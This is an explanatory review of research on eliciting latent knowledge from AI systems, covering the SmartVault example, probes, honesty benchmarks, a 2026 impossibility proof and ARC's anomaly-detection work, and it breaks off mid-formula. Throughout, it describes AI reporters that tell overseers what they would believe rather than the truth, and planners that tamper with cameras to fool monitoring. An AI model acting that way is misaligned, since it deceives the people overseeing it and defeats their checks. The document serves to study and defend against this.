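# Reading what language models know and believe: progress since 2021

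## The problem as it was posed in 2021

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC studies how to keep very capable AI systems doing what people intend.

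The problem arises from training, which adjusts a vast quantity of numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs score well. Developers therefore choose how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The model may pick up information that none of its outputs state. In a talk abstract that Adrian Gerlach posted online, Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. To do that well, it may work out the positions and velocities of the objects on screen, even though it is only asked for the frame. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but does not, or may not, report.

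EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from an AI research group, gives one reason not to rely on simply asking a language model what it knows. The model learns to continue text, and because people often write false things, the most likely continuation is not always true. Rewarding the model for answers that people judge correct can also fail, as the 2021 example shows.

### The SmartVault

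The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a single diamond. It has many sensors and moving parts, which can stop very skilled thieves if somebody operates them in the right order. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough, so an AI system operates it instead.

The core of that system is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still judge the predicted footage as good (the diamond sits on its pedestal) or bad (the pedestal is empty). Another model learns to imitate those judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

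In this arrangement, a plan's rating depends only on the camera's picture, so a plan that puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens rates as highly as one that stops the thief. A powerful enough search may well find such a plan. Christiano and colleagues agree that extra cameras are sensible, but they do not want to rely on them, because a capable planner could defeat those too. The owner would end up adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

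Does the predictor "know" about the screen? Christiano and colleagues argue that it must, because it predicts so well. Take a plan under which a thief sets up the screen and then leaves with the diamond. The camera will go on showing a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that picture. Had its computation tracked the theft and missed the screen, it would have forecast an empty pedestal. Had it missed both, it would have got this picture right by luck, and it would go wrong on the neighbouring plans in which the screen tears an hour later and the bare pedestal shows through. A predictor that is right across all of these cases must carry something inside it that varies with whether a screen is there. (A predictor that had only learned that vault footage usually shows a diamond would know nothing of the kind, but it would also be a bad predictor.)

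The 2021 report describes knowledge through informal signs rather than a formal definition. The two main signs are that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation is part of the reason the model predicts well. Both signs are present in the case of the screen. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer that reflected the predictor's knowledge, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner never understood how the tampering worked.

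### Two reporters that agree on every checkable question

To make such questions possible, Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the predictor, which they call the reporter. It has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions posed in ordinary language. Training it requires correct labels, which people can supply only where they understand what happened. The natural plan is therefore to let a weak AI run the vault, one whose attempts at tampering are clumsy and obvious, and to train the reporter on questions about those scenes. The developers then rely on the reporter for scenes that nobody can understand, which is known as easy-to-hard generalisation.

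The plan might work because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate that representation into words. A reporter that does this is called a direct translator. It finds the parts of the representation that correspond to the diamond and reads the answer from them.

But a very different reporter, the human simulator, would pass the same training. It uses only the footage and the actions from the predictor's picture of the vault, works out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how both reporters answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" in four scenes.

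| What happens | What the camera shows | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thief gets in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and tapes a crude photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond behind a perfect screen | The diamond | Yes (wrongly) | No | Yes |

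Only the first three scenes can enter the training set, because only there can a person supply the right label. The direct translator gives the truth, so far as the predictor has it, and the human simulator gives the person's conclusion. In these scenes the person's conclusion is true, so the two give the same answers and have equal errors on every training example. The labels therefore don't push gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers, towards either one. The result depends on something else, such as which of the two is simpler for a network to represent.

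Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If a person misses a screen and labels the scene "yes", the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume flawless labels, because they consider the problem hard enough without errors. If training yields the human simulator, the search again favours any plan that fools people, because the reporter gives the same answers a fooled person would.

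The same problem arises outside the vault example, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates it for software. An engineer labels code snippets as correct or faulty, and every label is right. A model trained on these labels might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal on the training data, but they give different answers when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call the second, unwanted policy an evaluation simulator, since whatever checks the answers need not be a person.

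They also clarify the word "latent". A fact is latent relative to somebody, which in ELK means whoever asks the question. The model need not have better sensors than that person. In one of their examples, a drone streams its camera feed and laser range data to a human operator. The operator receives exactly the same data as the drone's AI but cannot interpret the laser points. The AI may infer the size and distance of every object from them, and giving people more data would not close that gap.

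### When the concepts do not line up

The predictor may have nothing inside it that stands for the diamond. The description so far assumed that it does, which made the direct translator's task easy. When a model's internal concepts do not match human ones, this is called ontology mismatch.

In the report's example, a person thinks of the diamond as having a location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The predictor instead has one variable for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position, so it has no variable for the diamond's location. A direct translator can still answer by looping over the positions until it finds the diamond, checking which of the person's options covers those coordinates, and reporting that option.

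Here the translation is a few lines of code, but it grows longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, for instance if the predictor represents atoms and has no variable for "diamond". Christiano and colleagues did not think such a clean mismatch was very likely. They worried far more about messy ones, in which part of a network's reasoning has no short description in terms a person would recognise. The complexity of the human simulator depends on how complicated the human's picture of the world is, and does not increase with the size of the predictor. With a big enough mismatch, the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two reporters, so just penalising complexity, one of several strategies the report rejects, does not work. The argument does not establish whether real networks differ from us this much, which is an empirical question.

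### What would count as a solution

Christiano and colleagues compare any proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the model developers would have trained anyway, without trying to make it answer honestly. A solution consists of a modified model and a modified training procedure that meet these conditions.

- Training uses a similar amount of computation.
- The finished model runs in similar time to the benchmark.
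- When nobody asks it a question, it does its original job about as well.
- When somebody does ask, it never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another answer.

The conditions on speed and capability exist because somebody would deploy dishonest models if honest ones were much slower or weaker. A reporter can meet the condition on answers and still be wrong repeatedly, if the predictor it is attached to is ignorant.

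The worst-case standard makes the conditions severe because it rejects a method that fails in even one plausible case, however unlikely. The research proceeds as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it fails. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that methods that work on present systems could stop working, with little warning, soon after systems surpass people. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

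The severity about methods goes with modesty about questions. The report deals only with plain matters of fact whose answer would be clear to anybody who saw what happened. Suppose someone swaps your chair for an identical one while you are out of the room. A reporter that tells you nothing has happened to the chair is simply wrong. If someone replaces the chair splinter by splinter, whether it is still "the same chair" is a puzzle for philosophers, and a reporter does not fail by answering it either way. (It does fail if it says that nobody touched the chair.)

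The restriction is partly practical, because a failure on a plain question leaves little to argue about and the game can move on. It also reflects a bet that plain questions are enough. If people can find out whether they are really safe and whether their cameras show what is really there, they can put off the harder questions about what they want until they are wiser. Christiano and colleagues only sketch that argument, and a method could meet their conditions even if plain questions turn out not to be enough.

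### Activations, probes and AUROC

In experiments, the predictor is usually a language model, whose "internal picture" researchers can measure. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands, for each token. These numbers are the activations, and any latent knowledge the model has must show up in them at some point in the computation.

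A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. In the general method, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) sets out, researchers run inputs through the original model, collect the activations at some layer, and train the probe separately on those activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical procedure for truth. It feeds the model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", takes the activations at the last token, fits the probe on 70% of the statements and tests it on the remaining 30%.

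A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. This gives a score s = w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

Here is an invented example with only two activations per statement, weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0.

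| Statement | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Oslo is in Norway (true) | (1.0, −0.2) | 2.2 |
| Lima is in Peru (true) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| Cairo is in Chile (false) | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.9 |
| Rome is in Kenya (false) | (−0.4, 0.1) | −0.9 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1.0, 0.5) | −2.5 |

If every score above zero counts as "true", the probe classifies five of the six statements correctly and gets Cairo wrong. That count depends on the cut-off, so researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Three true and three false statements make nine pairs, and the true statement scores higher in all of them except Lima against Cairo, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has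 an AUROC of 1.0, and random guessing gives 0.5.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) confirms that guessing scores about 0.5 in practice. For probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary user prompts, randomly drawn directions scored about 0.5 at every layer of all six models, against 0.7 or more for the trained directions. AUROC does not measure how often a detector raises false alarms at the chosen cut-off. If 10 of 1,000 statements are lies, a detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest statements raises about 50 false alarms, and its AUROC can still look excellent.

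A good score also doesn't establish what the probe has found. Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, so Barez and colleagues recommend also pushing the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes. A probe is also a very small reporter, and if people can label its training statements correctly, the direction it finds might track either what is true or what people believe. Christiano and colleagues anticipated this problem even for single neurons, where a search for "there is a diamond" could turn up "a human thinks there is a diamond".

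### Honest and truthful

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, and most later work follows its definitions. A system is honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if what it states is true (in practice, nearly always true). Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a replica that fools the predictor as well as the owner. A reporter that then answers "the diamond is there" is honest, but its answer is false. ELK's goal is honesty in this sense. Friedl and colleagues make the definition exact by calling an answer honest if no other answer is more probable under the model's own picture of the world, given what it has observed.

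False statements therefore have two possible sources, which *Representation Engineering* (2023) separates as capability failures, where the model does not know the truth, and dishonesty, where it knows the truth but says something else. Checking a statement against the facts does not distinguish the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to do so by using one prompt to draw out a model's belief and another to tempt it to lie. It scores honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Larger models were more accurate but not reliably more honest. The benchmark takes the belief from another of the model's own answers, so it needs at least one prompt that gets a sincere reply, and ELK is about situations where nobody can count on that.

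*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that *honest* has no working definition where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. What it would mean for a network to believe something is in dispute. An honest system may also say false things. *Truthful AI* warns that a system under pressure to be honest, but with something to gain from a falsehood, could satisfy both incentives by coming to believe the falsehood.

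Researchers disagree about how much of the 2021 problem is still open. Some theorists think it is unsolved because no known training method rules out the human simulator, and Friedl and colleagues prove that methods that judge a model by its behaviour alone cannot rule it out with certainty. Many experimenters reply that truth is already readable. EleutherAI built on contrast-consistent search, which finds a probe without labels by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites the same line of work as a sign that models often hold the relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. Others think that useful detection does not need a full solution, because a lie detector that misses some lies can still be worth having if it is one of several safeguards.

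## The case that the original problem remains unsolved

Theorists who call ELK unsolved mean that nobody has described a training method that would produce an honest reporter no matter how the predictor reasons. Some current reporters may still be honest, and a solution may exist. Christiano and colleagues reached this view by inventing methods and looking for a situation in which each one would fail.

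### The builder and breaker game

In each round, the builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker responds with a test case that specifies how the predictor and the human labeller each reason. The builder says which reporter training should find in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead. The builder can then object that the case is implausible, ask for more detail and look for a contradiction. The breaker needs a new case if the objection succeeds, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. The game could end with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments, or with a case that no strategy can handle, which would give people reason to doubt that ELK is possible.

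The test cases in the 2021 report assume, for simplicity, that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. The predictor takes the footage so far and the planned actions as given and computes probabilities for all the other variables, including the footage to come. Real networks are surely messier than this. Christiano and colleagues reply that a test case must be possible but need not be likely. They argue that a method should work in this case, because neither logic nor physics prevents a predictor from reasoning partly in this way, and an honest reporter for such a predictor is easy to describe. They think the messiness of real networks would, if anything, make an honest reporter harder to train.

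The theorists reject a method on one counterexample because they fear that some methods, such as those that assume people can outthink the system, could fail suddenly once systems surpass people. This standard looks harsh compared with engineering, where a method that works nearly every time is usually worth having. Working on paper also lets researchers try many strategies in the time it takes to implement one, and study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show.

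The drawback is that the verdicts rest on argument. ARC's researchers play both parts, leave most steps informal, and use their own judgement to decide who has won a round. They treat a vague counterexample much as a mathematician treats an informal proof, as something they could make precise if asked.

### Labels from the person who planned the tampering

In the first round, the builder trains on scenes that people understand, and the human simulator passes because the labels record only what people would conclude. The builder then proposes getting labels from someone who knows more than the footage shows. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then records what really happened.

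Suppose people could think of a hundred software weaknesses in the vault's camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A colleague who sees the footage and the actions thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds that none of them was used, and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator, however, labels the example as tampering. A reporter that imitates the colleague now gets the example wrong and a direct translator gets it right, so training on these labels favours the direct translator.

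The breaker responds by proposing a better imitator. It uses only human concepts but searches for far longer than any human could, so it works through all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. Doing this perfectly would take an impossible amount of computation, so the breaker has the reporter do it only as well as it can. Such a reporter misses the operator's tampering only where the predictor has missed it too. The direct translator is also wrong in those cases, so no training example separates the two any more. After training, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory through a quirk of transistor physics that no person understands, and the imitator would report nothing unusual even though the predictor knows about the attack.

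Labels from insiders therefore expose a reporter that copies a naive observer, but not one that reasons as well as human concepts allow, because insiders plan with those same concepts.

### AI help for human understanding

If human concepts are the limit, the builder can try to extend them. People already do this by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants could do much of it faster. The operator would then use the improved understanding to plan tampering and label it correctly.

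The assistants might themselves be dishonest. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification try to prevent that by training AI systems only on tasks that can be broken into smaller and smaller pieces, until a person can check the smallest directly. Christiano, who had spent some time looking for obstacles to these proposals, thought the worst difficulties arise even when the proposals work. The breaker therefore accepts that the assistants are capable and honest, and objects to the resources needed to use them.

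The predictor learned about the world through gradient descent, while people doing science would have to reach the same knowledge through steps they can follow, and the two may not take the same amount of computation. For example, training a stronger version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation than training a system that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK is allowed only slightly more computation than developers would have needed for the model they would have built anyway, so the assistants may reach that limit before they have taught people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that imitates the best-informed human possible within that limit passes training but still misses tampering that people could detect only with more computation.

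The builder can go further with a speculative method called imitative generalisation, which uses gradient descent to search for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their AI-assisted predictions. People then adopt the change and use the new picture to label scenes. In the worst case, though, the picture that gives the best predictions has no concept of a "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopt it can predict the footage but can't say where the diamond is.

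The theorists didn't think this ended the matter. They compared it to being handed the source code of a simulation we live in. Discovering those rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but once we had the code and could watch it run, we might fairly quickly see how its parts match everyday objects. However, this is a hope about what people would recognise, and the builder needs a procedure that would let them recognise the right match for any predictor. Without one, people looking at the new picture are no better off than when they started. The theorists concluded that better labels could not be enough on their own and that training would also need some built-in preference for direct translation.

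### Penalising complexity

Developers can build in a preference by adding a penalty, called a regulariser, to the training score. If two reporters make equal errors, training should select the one with the smaller penalty.

One natural strategy is to penalise complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person sees the world, including how all of that person's concepts relate to each other, while the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. The builder can widen this gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. The direct translator then has to find only a few concepts, but the human simulator still needs the entire model to answer well.

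The breaker replies by enlarging the predictor, which can lengthen the translation but leaves the human simulator the same size. For example, the question might be how many people are in a room that the predictor represents as rigid bodies. If the predictor instead used molecules, then atoms, then physical fields, each change may lengthen the rule for translating its representation back into "people". At some point the translator becomes more complex than the human simulator, and the penalty pushes training towards the human simulator.

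Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and that it can't grow forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks, whose inner workings look complicated. A complexity penalty would therefore help with some predictors and hurt with others, and the developers could not tell from the reporter's answers in training which kind of predictor they had.

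### Penalising computation time

Penalising computation should favour a direct translator over a human simulator, even if the translator's rules are long. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to compute what a person would conclude from the footage.

A very large predictor weakens the argument here too. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the translator may have to consult a great many of them to answer even a simple question. But this time the human simulator's computation needn't stay fixed, because it does inference as well as it can and harder scenes require more of it. The translator reuses work the predictor has to do anyway, and the benefit of this reuse may keep growing as predictors grow.

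To win, the breaker has to argue that the inference needed in training isn't very hard. Problems that are too hard for any system don't help the builder, because they give the translator no advantage. Neither reporter could in practice recover the text of an encrypted message, for example. The builder would need a training set of problems that are hard for the human simulator, easy for the translator, and impossible to speed up in some other dishonest way. Nobody had such a set, but the theorists couldn't rule one out. They wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than earlier ones, and left the approach open for further work.

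They also tried penalizing the reporter for each step of the predictor's computation that it waits for. When the screen tears an hour after the theft, a translator can answer "the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator must wait until the predictor has predicted whether the camera will ever show the tear, because the conclusion of the person it simulates depends on that.

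The breaker's counterexample to this is a very careful robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the moment of tampering, the predictor hasn't yet worked out whether a theft will happen, but it has worked out that nobody will believe one did. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds a proof either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. In this case it stops early and answers that the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training examples, the penalty rewards it.

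In another variant, developers could penalise a reporter for working with too many predictors. Translation depends on fine details of one predictor, whereas the human simulator needs only the footage and actions, so it would work with many. A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising the predictor it belongs to and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. Memorising is easy if the predictor has a simple description, and a simple description can still produce an enormous model. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three short rules. A predictor built on those rules has a short description, however many cells it tracks.

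### Penalising inconsistency across inputs

All of these reporters answer questions about one scene at a time. The last main proposal is to compare answers across scenes. Suppose two scenes have almost identical actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator reports tampering only in the first, and someone who compares the answers may become suspicious. More generally, people could look for patterns in the answers that make more sense if the reporter is using a different model of the world from the predictor's.

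If the developers choose the sets of scenes at random, a dishonest reporter can't predict which other scenes its answer has to fit, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Telling the truth might then take less computation than any other way of staying consistent.

The breaker says that a dishonest reporter could try to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. Whether this works depends on whether a false but consistent set of answers exists and whether the reporter could find it with little computation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a set always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth, and in ordinary reasoning we also rely on preferences such as one for simple theories. They argue that the checks depend mostly on how people think, so the computation needed to pass them might stay the same as predictors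 grow, until cheating takes less computation than translation.

Of all their counterexamples, this is the only one they call "very far from watertight". They thought it quite possible that some consistency check gives direct translation a large computational advantage. (Contrast-consistent search also relies on consistency, though only between a statement and its negation.)

### The forecasts and the prize

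The 2021 report expresses some hope of solving the problem. The researchers first thought the hardest part was finding any training score that favors the translator. By the end, they believed several of their techniques handled the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance of a worst-case solution and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. His coauthors didn't all share these estimates.

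They were much less sure how much of the problem their test cases covered. The difficulty in every case is matching up two pictures of the world, and they could not say whether this made up 50% or 5% of what remained. A predictor might also train a smaller model in the middle of a calculation, for instance to simulate some objects quickly, and that inner model could have latent knowledge too. The reporter would then need an honest reporter for the inner model, but ordinary training does not stop it from building one that merely gives the answers people expect.

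On 3 January 2022, twenty days after Christiano and colleagues published the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies. The lowest prize required a strategy that survived the counterexamples published so far. The highest was for a new strategy that looked promising enough or that took a new idea to break. The post also lists features that make the remaining cases hard, including mismatches of any severity between the two Bayes nets.

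*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, which covered entries up to 14 January, and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. Over the whole contest, ARC counted 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, through 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, well below the $50,000 maximum.

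The totals show that outsiders could often make proposals that ARC's breaker needed some effort to defeat. They are weak evidence of how hard the problem is, because the contest ran for only about six weeks and, according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post urging people to enter, existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. Still, ARC judged none of the nearly 200 attempts worth its top prize, and Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as open in 2026.

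### A proof about training on behaviour

In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues formalized the simplest of the 2021 counterexamples, which were informal descriptions of what training might produce. They model the AI's surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for the AI's decisions and its training reward. In their running example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same reports and have no record of sunshine. They can reward a correct answer about temperature, but no reward they devise can depend directly on whether the sun was out.

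The AI has a model of its own, which may differ from the true one. Write o for everything it observes, Y for the variable in question, and Pr_A for probabilities under the AI's own model. An answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

An honest answer is the AI's best guess, so an AI that is 51% sure of a claim gives the same honest answer as one that is 99% sure of it.

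The proofs concern AIs that are "robustly capable", meaning that they choose the best policy according to their reward in every circumstance considered. If the wind gauge at the weather station jams at zero, a robustly capable AI stops relying on it and estimates the wind from the other readings. When an AI is capable enough and sees enough to identify the answer, its best guess is always correct, so the honest policies and the truthful policies are the same. It is therefore sensible to reward true answers wherever the developers can check them, but the difficulty is what the AI does where they can't.

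Let D be the AI's answer, E the answer the evaluator considers right, and S the set of circumstances that training covers. The reward in training is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

Theorem 5.1 deals with imperfect labels. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, somewhere in S, the AI's observations make one value the most probable verdict and a different value the most probable truth:

argmax_y Pr(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y Pr(Y = y | o),

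where argmax_y picks out the value y with the highest probability. In that case every robustly capable AI is dishonest, because the answer that earns the most reward is the evaluator's verdict. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an engineer labels 1,000 code snippets and always approves one particular kind of bug, which occurs in 50 of them. An AI that reports whether the code really works collects 950 points. An AI that predicts the engineer's label collects 1,000. Random slips do no such damage, because the AI can't predict them and the truth remains its best guess at the label.

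Christiano and colleagues worried less about bad labels. They argued that if training favoured honesty when the labels were perfect, it would still produce an honest reporter when the errors were few enough, and that developers could discard or recheck the most surprising examples. The two positions are compatible because Theorem 5.1 is about AIs that earn the highest reward available, and training that favours honesty might produce an AI that earns slightly less.

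Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result, and it grants the developers perfect labels. Assume that

- for every σ in S, the evaluator's best guess is the true one,
- for some σ′ outside S, the evaluator's best guess is wrong, and
- the training strategy is indifferent between AIs that are robustly capable on S.

Then training may output the evaluation simulator in place of an honest AI.

The proof compares a goal that gives a point for the answer that is most probably true with one that gives a point for D = E. The evaluator is right throughout S, so the same policies are optimal for both goals there. An AI that pursues D = E with complete competence everywhere is therefore also optimal on S by the standard of truth, and an indifferent training strategy may output it. At σ′, this AI repeats the evaluator's mistake. In the software example, σ′ is a batch of code written to contain failures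 too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer could tell whether the training snippets worked but can't tell whether this code does, and 1,000 correct labels, or even a million, can't distinguish an AI that reports whether code works from one that predicts what the engineer will conclude.

### How far the proof reaches

Friedl and colleagues prove that such training can't guarantee an honest AI, but they don't say how likely it is to fail. A method that produced an honest AI 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with their theorem. Anyone who holds to the worst-case standard would still reject that method, but someone who wants one good safeguard among several might be very happy with it.

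A strategy is "indifferent" between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Real training procedures are biased, since gradient descent finds some solutions far more easily than others. But the theorem still applies if nobody understands the bias. To avoid it, developers would need good reason to believe that training is biased towards honesty.

The diagrams assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside completely. The failure can therefore happen even when "diamond" means the same thing to both sides. The proof also doesn't show whether the harder mismatches raised in 2021 are real, and Friedl and colleagues wonder what an honest answer would be if the question refers to nothing in the AI's model. Theorem 5.1 has further technical conditions, including that the AI makes a single decision and that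 its answer changes nothing else that affects its reward. The proof of Theorem 5.2 doesn't rely on them.

The theorem covers the opening round of the 2021 game and the attempts to improve labels, unless those attempts produce an evaluator who is never wrong. It does not cover penalties on complexity and computation time, because these can distinguish between two reporters that give identical answers. Consistency checks depend only on answers, so the same reasoning applies to them unless every dishonest policy fails the checks, or passing them takes extra computation that training also penalises. Christiano and colleagues had already written that going beyond behaviour "seems necessary", and Friedl and colleagues have proved that it is necessary under the conditions stated.

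Experimenters can accept all of this and reply that the theorem leaves open the kind of method they use. A probe reads a model's activations, and requiring it to be linear strongly restricts what training can find. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest that future work use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, to provide the feedback for training honest systems.

This is a sound reply to the theorem, but it doesn't yet solve the 2021 problem. In the vault example, the reporter had access to the predictor's internal computation from the start, and the human simulator still passed training. Looking inside the model helps only if the method also has a way to distinguish the truth from the other things recorded there.

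A linear probe is far too small to simulate a human being, so it can't be a human simulator in the original sense. But the predictor may already contain a good model of what people believe, and a probe could read that model. Christiano and colleagues discuss reporters that use the predictor's model of humans, but only briefly, because a reporter that can't use that model may still be able to model humans by itself. A linear probe can't, so the remaining danger is that it reads the predictor's model. Correct labels can't rule this out, and only evidence about real networks can show whether a probe tends to find what is true or what people believe.

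## What the worst-case researchers have built since

In a later overview of its research, ARC writes that it no longer pursues most of the strategies in the 2021 report. Those strategies relied on a reporter, but ARC's next approach doesn't use one. Instead, the developers look for why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond, and they become suspicious when it expects one for a different reason.

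### The normal reason for seeing a diamond

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out this idea in late 2022. The developers start with scenes that they are sure involve no tampering and for which the predictor predicts that the cameras will show the diamond. The predictions for these scenes have a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it barely moves between frames. A mechanistic explanation is an account of how the predictor's weights produce that pattern.

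If the predictor simulates physics, the normal explanation might be that the image stays the same because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose that under some plan, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted footage looks the same, but the normal explanation doesn't apply because the atoms did not stay in place. The image matches only because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. The developers can reject this plan without working out what the robber did.

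Tampering with the cameras makes another step of the explanation false, because the light they record no longer comes from the diamond. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond would fail the test. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but in this case an enormous disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement.

Let f(x) measure how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will look safe in scene x, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted scenes. For a new scene x\*, the method tries to determine how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary among the trusted scenes. Mechanistic anomaly detection searches for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, even if they look normal, unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which searches for unusual inputs.

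This approach avoids two of the difficulties from 2021, because developers don't have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones or train a reporter that could turn into a human simulator. But they do need a set of scenes that is actually free of tampering, and a way to find explanations and test whether they apply.

ARC suggested small versions of the problem for experimenters. One uses the Game of Life, with two sensors far apart on the grid. In every training example, the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first because a single glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) has passed over both. The task is to notice when two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing by coincidence. Another has a language model write a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may not know the answer, or it may know it and think that the character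 doesn't.

### Explanations that are weaker than proofs

A program has to check whether an explanation applies to a new input, so the explanation must be formal rather than written in English. A mathematical proof would be precise enough, but ARC did not expect anyone to prove that the weights of a large physical simulator make diamonds stay where they are. It wanted a formal version of the looser reasoning that mathematicians and physicists use when they have no proof. This kind of reasoning, called a heuristic argument, gives a best guess based on the structure of a computation, and a better argument can overturn that guess. A typical step is to presume that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection.

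ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows why this could be useful. A detector might label a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by running random inputs would take roughly 10¹⁸ of them, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

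ARC's hope rests on its no-coincidence principle, the idea that if a computation does something that would be extremely improbable according to a simple heuristic argument, there is a structural reason for it. ARC does not expect people to understand these reasons. An explanation could be as long as the network and just as unreadable, because only another algorithm would use it.

For some years, ARC had no standard for when an explanation was good enough. ARC reports that in its early experiments on rare outputs of small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain sampling but not methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare output.

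### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more definite goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some algorithm can use the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

Write M for the network, θ for its weights and x for a random input. The algorithm G also receives an explanation π, which may be about as long as θ, and a tolerance ε. It may run for about as long as it takes to put 1/ε² inputs through the network, and its error must satisfy

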